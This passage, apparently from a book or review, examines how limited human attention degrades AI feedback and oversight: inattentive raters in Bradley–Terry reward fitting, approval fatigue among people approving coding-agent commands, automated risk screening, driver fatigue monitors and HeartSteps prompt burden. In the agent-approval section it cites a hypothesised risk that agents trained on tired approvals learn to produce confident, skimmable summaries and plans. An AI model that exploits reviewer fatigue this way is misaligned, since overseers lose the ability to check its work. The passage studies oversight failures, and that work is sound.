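Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2ε and 2y − x = 4ε, so x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3, as in Xing's derivation. These values put B above A by 2ε/3. The votes are inconsistent by 5ε in total, and the fit spreads this evenly, moving each pair by 5ε/3, which is enough to reverse A's narrow lead over B.

The result holds even when ε isn't tiny. If ε is 0.4 and each pair gets 100 votes, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins only 40 against A but 88 against C, for a total of 128. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by total wins, so B comes first. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to write like B, because raters could easily see that B was better than C.

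Collecting more votes would only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking, because the shares would settle at 60%, 60% and 88%. The ranking also depends on which pairs the company compares, and it would get the right order if it compared only A with B.

### Why votes alone cannot separate reward from attention

Even a more sophisticated program can't estimate attention along with the rewards from the votes alone if the defaults are free to vary. The votes on a pair reveal only the sum η + βΔ. Xing proves that any rewards and any levels of attention can then fit the votes exactly, because each default can be set to make up whatever is missing. The defaults play the same part here as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

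Ruling out defaults solves part of the problem, because limited attention can then weaken a majority but cannot reverse it. The votes in the example are then enough to rank A above B and B above C, and reading the ranking directly from the majorities would work better than using the fitted scores. But the sizes of the differences remain unknown. True rewards of 100, 1 and 0 would fit the same votes as 2, 1 and 0 if raters gave less attention to the pairs that include A.

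Low attention also makes each vote less informative. When votes are nearly even, the share for the better answer exceeds one half by about βΔ/4, while chance typically moves the share among n votes by about 1/(2√n). The votes are a useful guide to the better answer only if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which requires n to be at least about 4/(βΔ)². Halving attention therefore quadruples the number of votes needed, and with zero attention no number is enough. By Xing's exact bound, a company that accepts a 5% risk of picking the wrong answer needs at least about 20 votes when βΔ is 0.4 and about 81 when it is 0.2.

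This matters for companies that save money by asking raters to compare the pairs of outputs the companies are least sure how to rank. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote is most informative when the two outputs are closest to equally likely to win. But if the odds are even because raters cannot see the difference, the company is paying for random votes.

### Signs of limited attention in real data

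Scores can fit the votes only if the differences between them are consistent around any loop of comparisons, so researchers can test whether real votes meet this condition. Xing ran the test on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds could not come from any set of scores. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

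The inconsistency is small, and the best single scores predict the votes almost as well as the actual win rates do. It also weakened when Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models (p = 0.06). Limited attention is one possible cause, but visitors who ask about poetry and visitors who ask about code may also prefer different models, and pooling their votes can create loops even if everyone reads carefully. The test also can't detect a preference for a familiar format if it is equally strong in every comparison, because it then acts as a fixed bonus to some answers and the scores still add up perfectly.

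For more direct evidence, Xing used an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. The most sensitive person responded to that difference six times as strongly as the least sensitive. This range combines attention with eyesight and effort, and the formula cannot separate them.

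The experimenters also recorded response times and eye movements. A single choice gave a fair amount of information about which bar was closer to the target (0.33 bits) but almost none about how much closer (0.0001 bits). Response time gave more information about the size of the difference (0.035 bits), because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. When people looked at one bar for a second longer than the other, the log odds of choosing it were 0.91 higher, nearly the same increase as for one step of true difference. People may look longer at what they are about to choose, so this does not show that gaze changes choices.

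Xing suggests using decision times, which rating platforms often record, to distinguish close comparisons from ones where raters missed something. The idea is promising, but the bars contain no easily missed error like a wrong dose in the fourth paragraph of an AI's answer. A rater who never notices such an error might choose quickly and confidently.

### Giving less weight to inattentive votes

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how attentive ordinary users are when a chatbot occasionally shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Users know what they wanted from their own question, but they don't have to read both answers before choosing. The proposal is to take the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. Someone who reads carefully should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while someone who clicks at random will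 choose it half the time.

In their model, a user with attentiveness a, between 0 and 1, chooses the stronger model with probability

1/2 + a(μ − 1/2),

where μ is how often a fully attentive person would choose it. If μ is 0.8, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in 40 of 50 comparisons on average, and a user with attentiveness 0.2 picks it in 28. An algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across all users and estimating it for each user, until the estimates settle.

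Reward and attention are again hard to separate. A user who chooses the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive when μ is 0.6, or barely attentive (a = 0.2) when μ is 1. Cai and Li therefore estimate μ by having experts judge a few dozen comparisons. They tested the method on 400 simulated users, each making 50 comparisons. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users before training raised the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, for example from 63% to 67% in one test and from 67% to 68% in another. When both answers came from the same model, dropping users this way did not help, as expected.

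The simulated users behaved as the model assumed, so these results are weak evidence about real people. The main version assumes the same μ for everyone, so a user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the company would discard a real preference. The model also gives each person one fixed level of attentiveness, so it would treat Nadia's first comparison of the day like her seventieth. Cai and Li suggest letting attention vary with the answers, since people may read long ones less carefully.

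*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) does account for changes during the day. Its program assigns each item to a labeller based on past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and it reduced labelling errors compared with ignoring mood and fatigue. The labellers were again simulated, and the program received their fatigue levels as inputs. With real people, those levels would first have to be measured or estimated.

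Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, adjust individual votes instead. They are concerned with systematic errors such as the one in the Linda problem, a well-known experiment. People read that Linda studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most then judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. In their method, an AI judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects such a bias, and the reliability parameter for that vote becomes

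β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ sets how biased a vote can look before the method reduces its weight, β, and k sets how sharply the weight falls. A vote that looks sound gets a β near 1, while one that looks biased gets a β near 0 and hardly affects training. Because D depends on the answer the person chose, the vote of someone who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps full weight.

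Horter and colleagues trained language models on comparisons in which three out of four votes favoured the biased answer. On the larger of their two datasets, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training. Training with β adjusted for each vote raised that to 67.6%, while training with the same β for every vote lowered it to about 1.7%, because the model learned the bias.

The results depend on how well the judge recognises bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was close to guessing, accuracy barely changed. The researchers also generated the biased votes themselves, and every test question had a known right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting an AI system decide that people did not mean what they chose risks paternalism,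 but they reply that they discount votes only where psychologists have documented an error. This defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, but it would not cover a judge that discounted Nadia's taste in jokes.

Neither remedy would help much with the paracetamol question. Nadia may be an attentive rater who missed one error, and a judge able to spot the wrong dose could have scored the answers without her. Xing argues that help for raters is useful to the extent that it makes them more attentive to the comparisons that matter. For example, a tool that highlighted the two conflicting doses would let Nadia use what she knows when she votes.

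### Approving what an agent does

Many people now approve an AI's actions as well as its answers. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, often ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. These requests are much like the one Maya got about Saturday's shift, but a programmer may get hundreds in a day.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approved 97% of its requests for permission. Most of the commands were probably safe, and a careful person would have approved those too, so the high rate is not in itself evidence of carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they do not approve everything. But people often reject a plan because they want something different, which is easier to notice than a dangerous command.

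Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

These numbers come from a company explaining why it was replacing human approval with its own automated check. The testers worked in a study environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own files. If the testers who clicked fastest also reached 50 requests soonest, part of the decline would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue. Still, a fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request because they have already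 approved so many.

The same pattern appeared with older technology. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from the early 2010s in which few people read the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and people accepted familiar-looking consent forms out of habit. With agents, the request may also leave out what a person needs to know. For instance, a short command to run a script doesn't show what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reported incidents of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was too uninformative to judge.

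People who repeatedly approve an AI agent's work may have stopped checking it or may be supervising it differently, and a log of approvals would look much the same in both cases. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes data in which experienced users let the agent work alone more often and also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. Some of them had apparently shifted their attention from single steps to the work as a whole.

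Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that if developers count a tired person's approval as a success, training may lead agents to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Approval would then become easier to get and less informative. They present this as a risk, not as something they have observed.

### Feeling careful and being careful

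A person can miss a problem without being tired or bored. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with some programming experience to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 such errors (39%).

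Confidence was a poor guide to who had missed an error. In 79% of the tasks where participants missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking how thoroughly they had checked worked somewhat better, but mainly for comparing a person with themselves. People who caught one error and missed the other usually reported checking more thoroughly when they caught it. An agent could perhaps learn from self-reports when a particular user is checking more thoroughly than usual, but it could not use them to rank users.

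Sensors did not help much either. Smartwatch readings of heart rate and breathing did not distinguish caught errors from missed ones, and eye movements gave inconsistent results. Time on task was more useful. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they fixed the error, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

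Slow responses indicated difficult choices in the experiment with tilted bars, but slow work was associated with success in the programming tasks. A system that used response time to estimate attention would have to learn what slowness means in each kind of task. Even then, it would mistake an interruption, such as a user answering the door, for careful thought.

An obvious failure made people more careful, but one success afterwards may be enough to undo that effect. When a task with a hidden error came straight after one in which the checks had failed, participants caught 12 of 24 errors. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. These groups are small. Tasks also varied a lot in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

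### Asking less often

If every request uses up some attention, an agent could protect people by asking less. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who judges perfectly for the first C requests and then gets steadily worse:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, number of requests − C)).

A program scores the risk of each of an AI's actions and asks a human reviewer about those above a threshold. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one sends so many requests that it tires the reviewer, who then misses more of them. For example, a reviewer might catch every dangerous action up to the 25th request, half of them at the 50th, and only one in five from the 65th onwards.

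Turan tried this on 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be hard to judge. With C at 25, asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while asking about 64% of actions let through 42%. With C at 50, the best rate rose to 72% of actions. The system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, which also models an expert's fatigue, worked even for simulated experts who tired at rates it hadn't been trained on.

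As Turan says, the benefit of making fewer requests follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. Anthropic's experiment gives reason to doubt the size of that benefit. Turan assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, but Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If that figure is typical, keeping reviewers fresh would raise the share they catch only from about 5% to about 17%. For such reviewers, the content of a request probably matters more than the number of requests.

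Designers have several ways to change both. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the main ones. An agent can ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. It can offer a button that always allows one kind of action, which saves effort but gradually widens what the agent may do unsupervised. It can also work freely inside a closed-off environment, which is safe only if someone has set up the environment correctly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies standing rules that people without a software background write in plain language. Maya, for example, might tell her assistant to hold all requests after nine. Such rules let people decide before they are tired, but a rule made in advance may not fit what happens later.

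Screening by risk is meant to interrupt people only when an action looks dangerous. In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found no commercial product that used it. Anthropic's automated check comes close, and in August the company made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. After a block, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking about individual actions.

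Of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check involved serious harm that the user had not asked for. Users had chosen which to use, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also reports that business users with the automated check completed about 25% more code changes. The company therefore has a commercial reason to interrupt people less. This matches users' interest in fewer interruptions, but the company would have the same reason even if the check were less accurate.

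*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) objects that users often have to choose between constant requests and an automated reviewer they have little or no control over. Anthropic, however, lets users add rules about what the reviewer must never allow. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, which means they will see fewer requests, but each one will matter more.

Making fewer requests tires users less, but it can leave them unprepared to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets at intervening. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of the work and eventually lose some of their skill. Turan's simulation leaves out this effect, because its reviewer always performs best when they have had nothing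 to review.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest measures that address both problems. An agent could finish a meaningful piece of work and present all its changes together, so that a person can judge them in context. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them do some of the work without AI. They could also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether reviewers catch them. This tests whether anyone is checking the output, which a count of approvals does not, and an outside auditor could repeat the test.

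Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer who learns that a reviewer misses more errors planted as a test after four o'clock could end her shift earlier or hold the record against her at her next appraisal.

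## Driver monitors and health coaching apps that estimate fatigue and burden

Some engineers design systems around people's limits from the start, whereas companies often learn that a reviewer was tired only after something goes wrong. Driver monitors estimate whether a driver is falling asleep or looking away, and warn them. Health coaching apps prompt people to walk, stretch or relax, and a few also estimate burden, the accumulated strain of all those prompts on a person.

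### How a car estimates sleepiness

Suppose Maya is driving home on the motorway after a late shift. While she is alert, she makes many small steering corrections. As she gets drowsy, she makes fewer of these and more large, fast ones, and the car wanders more within its lane. The car can measure these changes without a camera pointed at her face, but the measurements don't show the cause, since a crosswind or a search for her sunglasses could produce much the same pattern.

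The first production car with a driver fatigue monitor was a Volvo that tracked lane position with a forward-facing camera, according to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report from the British transport research organisation TRL. Many later cars relied mainly on steering, often combined with journey length and time of day. Other systems point a camera at the driver, which can measure how far and how often the eyelids close.

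To test a monitor, a manufacturer needs another measure of sleepiness to compare it with. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, uses the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). At level 7 they are sleepy but need no effort to stay awake, and at level 8 they need some effort. A car must warn its driver at level 8 and may do so at level 7.

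The rule covers cars, vans, lorries and buses that can go faster than 70 km/h, and the monitor only has to work above roughly that speed. Drivers in towns steer and brake so irregularly that current technology has trouble detecting fatigue, and most fatigue sets in on long drives at constant speed. According to the Commission, fatigue is a factor in 10–25% of road crashes in the EU.

### What the EU test measures

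No machine can imitate a person getting drowsy, so manufacturers have to test their systems on people. They need at least ten participants, who drive in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup, and who rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. A warning counts as correct if the rating just before or after it is 7 or higher. If a participant reaches level 8 and gets no warning, the system has usually missed a case. The manufacturer then calculates, for each participant,

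sensitivity = correct warnings / (correct warnings + misses).

The average sensitivity across participants must be above 40%, or 35% if the test takes place on an open road. The Commission chose a level it considered attainable, given how immature the technology was. A monitor that caught every case in half the participants and none in the other half would average 50% and pass. It would fail the criterion the Commission prefers, which requires a sensitivity above 20% for 95% of participants, but manufacturers may use either criterion.

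The rule requires manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no numerical limit on false alarms. A car that warned every driver every five minutes would have perfect sensitivity. As a hypothetical example, suppose that drivers reach level 8 on 100 of 1,000 long drives, and that a monitor warns on 40 of those drives and on 10% of the other 900. The driver is then drowsy on only 40 of the 130 drives with a warning (31%). The absence of a warning is not very reassuring either, because the driver is drowsy on 60 of the 870 drives without one (7%), compared with 10% of all drives.

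The scale is another source of error. As Krizan and Curran noted, people who have lost sleep judge their own impairment poorly, and being questioned every five minutes may also help keep them awake. The rule allows for some unreliability by having the manufacturer leave out the data if, for example, a participant goes from 6 to 8 and then back to 6. Manufacturers can also replace the self-ratings with a more direct measure, such as brain activity, eyelid closure, or the judgement of at least three sleep experts who watch video of the driver. They must then show that their threshold corresponds to level 8 on the scale, so even the physiological measures depend on how sleepy people feel.

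Even a monitor that detects drowsiness well may not get drowsy drivers off the road. The rule recommends muting the warnings during the test, because a warning could change how sleepy the participant is, so the test does not measure how drivers respond to warnings. Maya cannot switch off the monitor, but she can switch off its warnings until she next starts the car. If she leaves them on, they may get louder until she responds. But the manufacturer may count steadier driving as a response, so she could end the warning by concentrating for a few minutes and then keep driving home.

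The rule does not require manufacturers to report how many drivers switch off the warnings, or how often the warnings are wrong in everyday use. Without those figures, the 40% threshold is a poor guide to how many crashes these systems prevent.

A car can also respond without the driver's cooperation. *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2024), a draft protocol from the car safety rating organisation Euro NCAP, describes a "high sensitivity mode". In this mode, a car that has classified its driver as impaired uses its other safety systems to warn or intervene earlier. The car uses its estimate to make up for Maya's slower reactions, even if she ignores the first warning.

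### Distraction is easier to test

The EU has a separate rule for drivers who look away from the road. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), a car must warn drivers who keep looking down, for example at their lap or the central screen, for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. According to Europalov, a Norwegian website on European law, all new vehicles covered by the rule must have the system from 7 July 2026.

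These limits are generous. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 107 metres in 3.5 seconds. A technical study for the European Commission cites research in which looking away from the road for more than two seconds significantly increased crash risk. The warning also responds to single long glances, so a driver who looks up briefly between three-second looks at a phone may never trigger it, depending on how long the manufacturer requires the driver to look up before the count restarts.

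In the official test, a driver looks at up to fourteen places in the car, such as each knee, the glove box and the gear lever, and waits for a warning. The car fails if it gives no warning for one of these places and again gives none in two repeat tests. The test needs only one driver, by default someone with no glasses, hat or beard, but the manufacturer must also provide evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population.

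Anyone with a stopwatch and a safe place to drive could repeat the distraction test on a finished car. The drowsiness test is much harder to repeat. Inspectors mainly check the manufacturer's documents and data, then try one procedure the manufacturer has proposed, with up to two repeats if no warning appears. The distraction test is simpler because it measures only where a person is looking, so Maya could pass it by watching the road while planning her weekend.

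### HeartSteps and prompts that wear out

A driver who isn't drowsy loses little when the monitor gives no warning, but a health app has to keep prompting people to be useful, and the prompts can wear out their patience.

HeartSteps, a phone app developed by researchers in the United States, encourages people to walk more. Its first trial followed 44 adults for six weeks. Up to five times a day, the app either sent each person a suggestion or did not, at random. The researchers then compared steps over the next 30 minutes with and without a suggestion. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, can show how the effect of a suggestion changes from week to week. On average, a walking suggestion added 59 steps (24%), but the effect shrank over the six weeks from 271 extra steps at the start.

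As in HeartSteps, motivational texts in a six-week study of students became less effective over time, according to *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity*, a protocol for a later trial. People may have got used to the messages (habituation) or grown tired of them. Step counts alone cannot distinguish the two, though a person who has stopped noticing prompts is probably better off than one who resents them.

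*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm designed for the second trial, which learns when to send a suggestion. The participants had mildly high blood pressure and wore a fitness tracker. At five times a day chosen by the participant, the algorithm checks whether a suggestion is acceptable. It sends nothing if, for instance, the person seems to be driving. Otherwise it predicts how much a suggestion would increase walking over the next 30 minutes, based on the person's location, how much their activity at that hour has varied over the past week, how much they use the app and how many prompts they have had recently. The algorithm starts with estimates from the first trial and updates them every night with the participant's own data.

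It keeps track of recent prompts with a variable called dosage:

new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the app has sent any suggestion since the last decision.

Dosage approaches 20 if a person gets a prompt every time and falls back towards zero if they get none. Each prompt's contribution halves in just under three days. Liao and colleagues chose this variable because suggestions in the first trial seemed to work less well when dosage was high. They use it as a stand-in for burden, but it measures only what the app has done, so two people with the same dosage may feel very different levels of burden.

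The algorithm then works out what a prompt now would cost later. It estimates the person's future activity twice, once on the assumption that it sends a prompt and once on the assumption that it does not:

future cost = γ × (later activity without a prompt now − later activity with one).

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later activity. Of the six values Liao and colleagues tried in simulations, 0.9 worked best. At that value, activity two days away counts about a third as much as activity now.

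The algorithm sends a suggestion with a probability equal to its confidence that the immediate benefit outweighs the future downside, kept between 10% and 80%. These limits keep some randomness in every decision, so the algorithm keeps learning and researchers can later compare what happened with and without a suggestion.

### Why counting only the immediate response sends too many

Suppose Leo installs a walking app with the same five slots a day. When his dosage is zero, a prompt gets him to walk 100 extra steps, and each unit of dosage reduces that number by 8. These numbers are invented and ignore differences between times of day.

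An algorithm that maximizes steps over only the next half hour sends a prompt whenever the prompt would add any steps, which is whenever dosage is below 12.5. Dosage soon rises to about that level and stays there, so the algorithm keeps sending prompts that add almost no steps. The table compares this algorithm with some fixed schedules after dosage has settled.

| When the app sends a prompt | Prompts per day | Extra steps per prompt | Extra steps per day |
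|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever it would add any steps | about 3 | 0 to 5 | under 16 |
| Every second slot | 2.5 | 22 | 55 |
| Every third slot | 1.7 | 49 | 82 |
| Every fourth slot | 1.25 | 63 | 79 |

The short-sighted algorithm sends the most prompts and gets the fewest steps. It correctly estimates the immediate effect of each prompt but ignores the effect on later ones. Suppose the app already sends a prompt in every third slot and could add one in the slot after a scheduled prompt. The extra prompt would add about 44 steps immediately. It would also raise Leo's dosage for weeks, by a gradually shrinking amount, and so reduce the steps gained from the scheduled prompts by about 53 in total. The algorithm sends the extra prompt because it counts only the 44 steps.

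The penalty for sending a prompt would be even larger if Leo were likely to delete the app. But if he walked just as much and found the prompts irritating, the algorithm would add no penalty, because it protects him from burden only as far as burden reduces his step count. Maya's assistant had the same gap, because it counted acceptances and did not measure her regret.

### How HeartSteps worked in practice

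Liao and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated versions of 37 people from the first trial. For 29 of them, it produced more activity than an algorithm that maximised only the immediate response. The two algorithms also estimated the effect of a suggestion differently, so accounting for a suggestion's later downsides may not explain all of the improvement. The simulated people also responded to dosage as the researchers had assumed in their model.

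Results from the first eight participants in the field were mixed. Seven walked more after their slots than in the week before the suggestions began, and the average increase across all eight was 125 steps per half hour. This before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as the app's other features. The algorithm was also slow to detect limits in two participants. One responded well at first but less from around 10 July, after many suggestions, and the algorithm did not start to reduce the chance of a prompt until about 16 July. Another eventually showed no sign of benefit, yet the app still sent suggestions with a probability of 20–40%. The researchers judged this too high and began to revise the algorithm.

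Later versions are meant to represent burden more directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) includes an early plan for the fifth HeartSteps study. The plan models a person's daily engagement with the app as a separate result of the prompts, alongside their commitment to being active. The app could then detect that someone was losing interest before their walking declined.

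Researchers can also use simulations to look for problems before anyone enrols in a trial. In *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a program that simulates groups of HeartSteps users. They trained it first on activity data from about 1,500 people who received no prompts and then on data from earlier trials. It reproduced daily patterns and differences between people better than simpler simulators did. They have not yet used it to choose an algorithm for a real trial. It also generates only hourly step counts, so an algorithm that annoyed people without changing how much they walked would look harmless in the simulation.

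### Limiting prompts without estimating burden

HeartSteps also reminds people to stand up after long periods of sitting. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a target of 1.5 reminders a day on average, which the researchers set in advance to reduce burden. The algorithm also has to spread the reminders evenly over the times when a person is sitting, although the number of those times isn't known beforehand. If there were known to be 20 in the next four hours, and the target for that period were half a reminder on average, the algorithm would send one each time with a probability of 0.5 / 20, or 2.5%.

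Among 82 participants, the algorithm met the target on average but not for every individual. Unlike an estimate of burden, a fixed target does not depend on a correct user model, and an auditor can check it by counting messages. But it is crude, because it allows the same number of reminders for someone who likes them and someone who is close to giving up on the app.

Participants could also tell the app when they did not want to be disturbed, and it sent them no reminders at those times. The stored data contain only one marker for every kind of unavailability, so researchers cannot tell whether a person had asked for quiet, had just been for a long walk or had a watch that had lost its connection. They therefore cannot verify from the data that the app respected these requests.

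### Predicting when someone will respond

Other researchers try to use phone and wearable data to find good moments to send a prompt. They call someone receptive who can take in a message, think about it and use it. Most studies have to measure receptivity by whether the person responds.

*Detecting Receptivity for mHealth Interventions in the Natural Environment* (Mishra, Künzler and colleagues, 2021) reviews several earlier attempts to predict when people will respond to prompts. In a study of 30 people, a program predicted responses with 77.9% accuracy, but the prompts were survey questions that participants were paid to answer. Accuracy can also mislead, because if people answered three quarters of all prompts, a program that always predicted an answer would be 75% accurate. In another study, of 189 people who used a walking coach called Ally, the program's F1 score was 77% higher than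 that of a random guess. The F1 score combines the share of receptive moments that a program finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct.

Both of those tests used data that had already been collected, whereas Mishra and colleagues used programs to time messages to 83 people over three weeks. One program learned from the earlier Ally study and then stayed fixed, while another kept learning about each person. The programs increased receptivity by up to 40% compared with messages sent at random times. Responses to the random messages declined during the study, while responses to the fixed program held steady and responses to the learning program rose. Good timing may delay the decline seen in HeartSteps, although three weeks is a short time. An earlier trial of a stress-management app found no difference between predicted and random times. Mishra and colleagues suggest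 that the trial relied on less useful signals and too little data.

Sahu, Sneh and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions*, asked people directly why a moment was unsuitable. For two weeks, 70 students received hourly notifications from morning to evening. Those who tapped on one reported what they were doing and saw a suggestion, such as doing neck rolls or calling someone they loved. They could answer "Yes", "No" if they did not want to do the task, or "Yes, but not feasible right now" if they were willing but their situation prevented it.

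Sahu and colleagues used a learning algorithm to choose the suggestions and judged it by a reward for suggestions that were both acceptable and feasible. The average reward was above their baseline of 0.5 in every context. Evenings were the most feasible time, and students were more willing when they were walking or eating. However, the students did not have to carry out the tasks, so answering "Yes" did not commit them to anything. The researchers also left out four people who had responded to fewer than 20 notifications and who may have had the least time or energy to respond.

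### Capacity or compliance

A response shows that a person complied with a prompt, but it is weaker evidence that they had the capacity to use the prompt. They might tap on a message because it helps them, because they want it gone, or because they have nothing else to do.

Rewards can also raise the response rate. In *Translating Behavioral Theory into Technological Interventions*, Rabbi, Philyaw-Kotov and colleagues (2016) designed an app that asked adolescents and young adults about substance use every day. Its incentives were based on operant conditioning, the psychology of learning through rewards. In a 30-day test, participants answered about as often as people in earlier studies that had paid nearly seven times as much. This is useful for research, but it doesn't show that the participants had more energy for questions. A program that estimated receptivity from their answers would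 mostly measure how well the incentives worked.

Someone who wants to use up a person's attention can use the same predictions. Mishra and colleagues describe a system that detected when people were probably bored and then sent them entertaining content, which they were more likely to engage with. A bored person has time to spare and may welcome something to read. But if Leo is lying in bed, unable to put his phone down, he is highly receptive in the sense that he is likely to engage, and he would be better off without the message.

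A missing response is just as hard to interpret. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, Zhao (2026) warns that it may mean someone has given up on a program, so it should not count as a neutral result. If an algorithm learns only from people who still respond, it may rate its prompts as welcome while the most burdened users are leaving.

The three answers in the students' app are a simple improvement because they separate "cannot" from "does not want to". However, they depend on honest reports, and the question is one more interruption. Users could also describe their condition in free text. The survey of reinforcement learning describes a language model that reads a message such as "my leg is sore today" and then changes or blocks a suggestion to exercise. A system that used only step counts would need days of data to detect the problem, and might still mistake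 an injury for a lack of interest.

### Why these cases are easier, and what they cost

In both cases the designers could say fairly precisely what they were looking for. Level 8 on a sleepiness scale is a rough measure, but it gives engineers a target and inspectors something to check. Test drivers also rate their own sleepiness independently of the monitor, so the manufacturer cannot improve the monitor's score just by adjusting its self-assessment. HeartSteps has a good independent measure of benefit, the tracker's step count, but no comparable measure of burden.

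Neither system's developer gains much by exploiting users' limits. A carmaker earns nothing when Maya nods off, and people take fewer steps when HeartSteps wears them out. A company that adds break reminders to a chatbot has less incentive to respect limits, because users who take breaks use its product less. But even a carmaker whose system comfortably exceeds 40% may prefer to have it warn less often, because buyers notice false alarms and rarely notice a missing warning.

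Zhao points out that health apps usually reward short-term behaviour, which may not lead to better long-term health. A commercial walking app might even reward visits to the app, since visits are easy to count and attractive to advertisers. The dosage variable would then help the app find the number of prompts that brought Leo back most often, which may not be the number that got him to walk most.

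Both kinds of system must also observe people closely. The students' app recorded calls, app use and physical activity, as well as location every 15 minutes. Three students at the briefing declined to take part because of privacy concerns. The EU rules for driver monitors are stricter. A drowsiness monitor must work without biometric information, and a distraction monitor may use a camera but may not identify the driver. Both may keep only the data they need to function, within a closed system.

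These restrictions protect Maya if she drives for a living, because they make it harder for an employer to collect a record of every night she was tired. They also make it harder for researchers to find out how often the warning came too late.

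## Recommender systems and users who cannot easily stop

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or songs a person sees next. The companies that run them can measure what people click on and how long they stay, but they rarely find out whether people are glad they stayed. Most of these companies therefore rely on revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want. The assumption fails for someone who keeps watching when they would rather be asleep, so a company that relies on it can harm its users while trying to please them.

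Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a company that infers what users want from their engagement to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. In their model, a platform aims only to benefit its users but can observe only their engagement. They leave out profit on purpose, to show how much can go wrong even without it.

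### Two selves and four numbers

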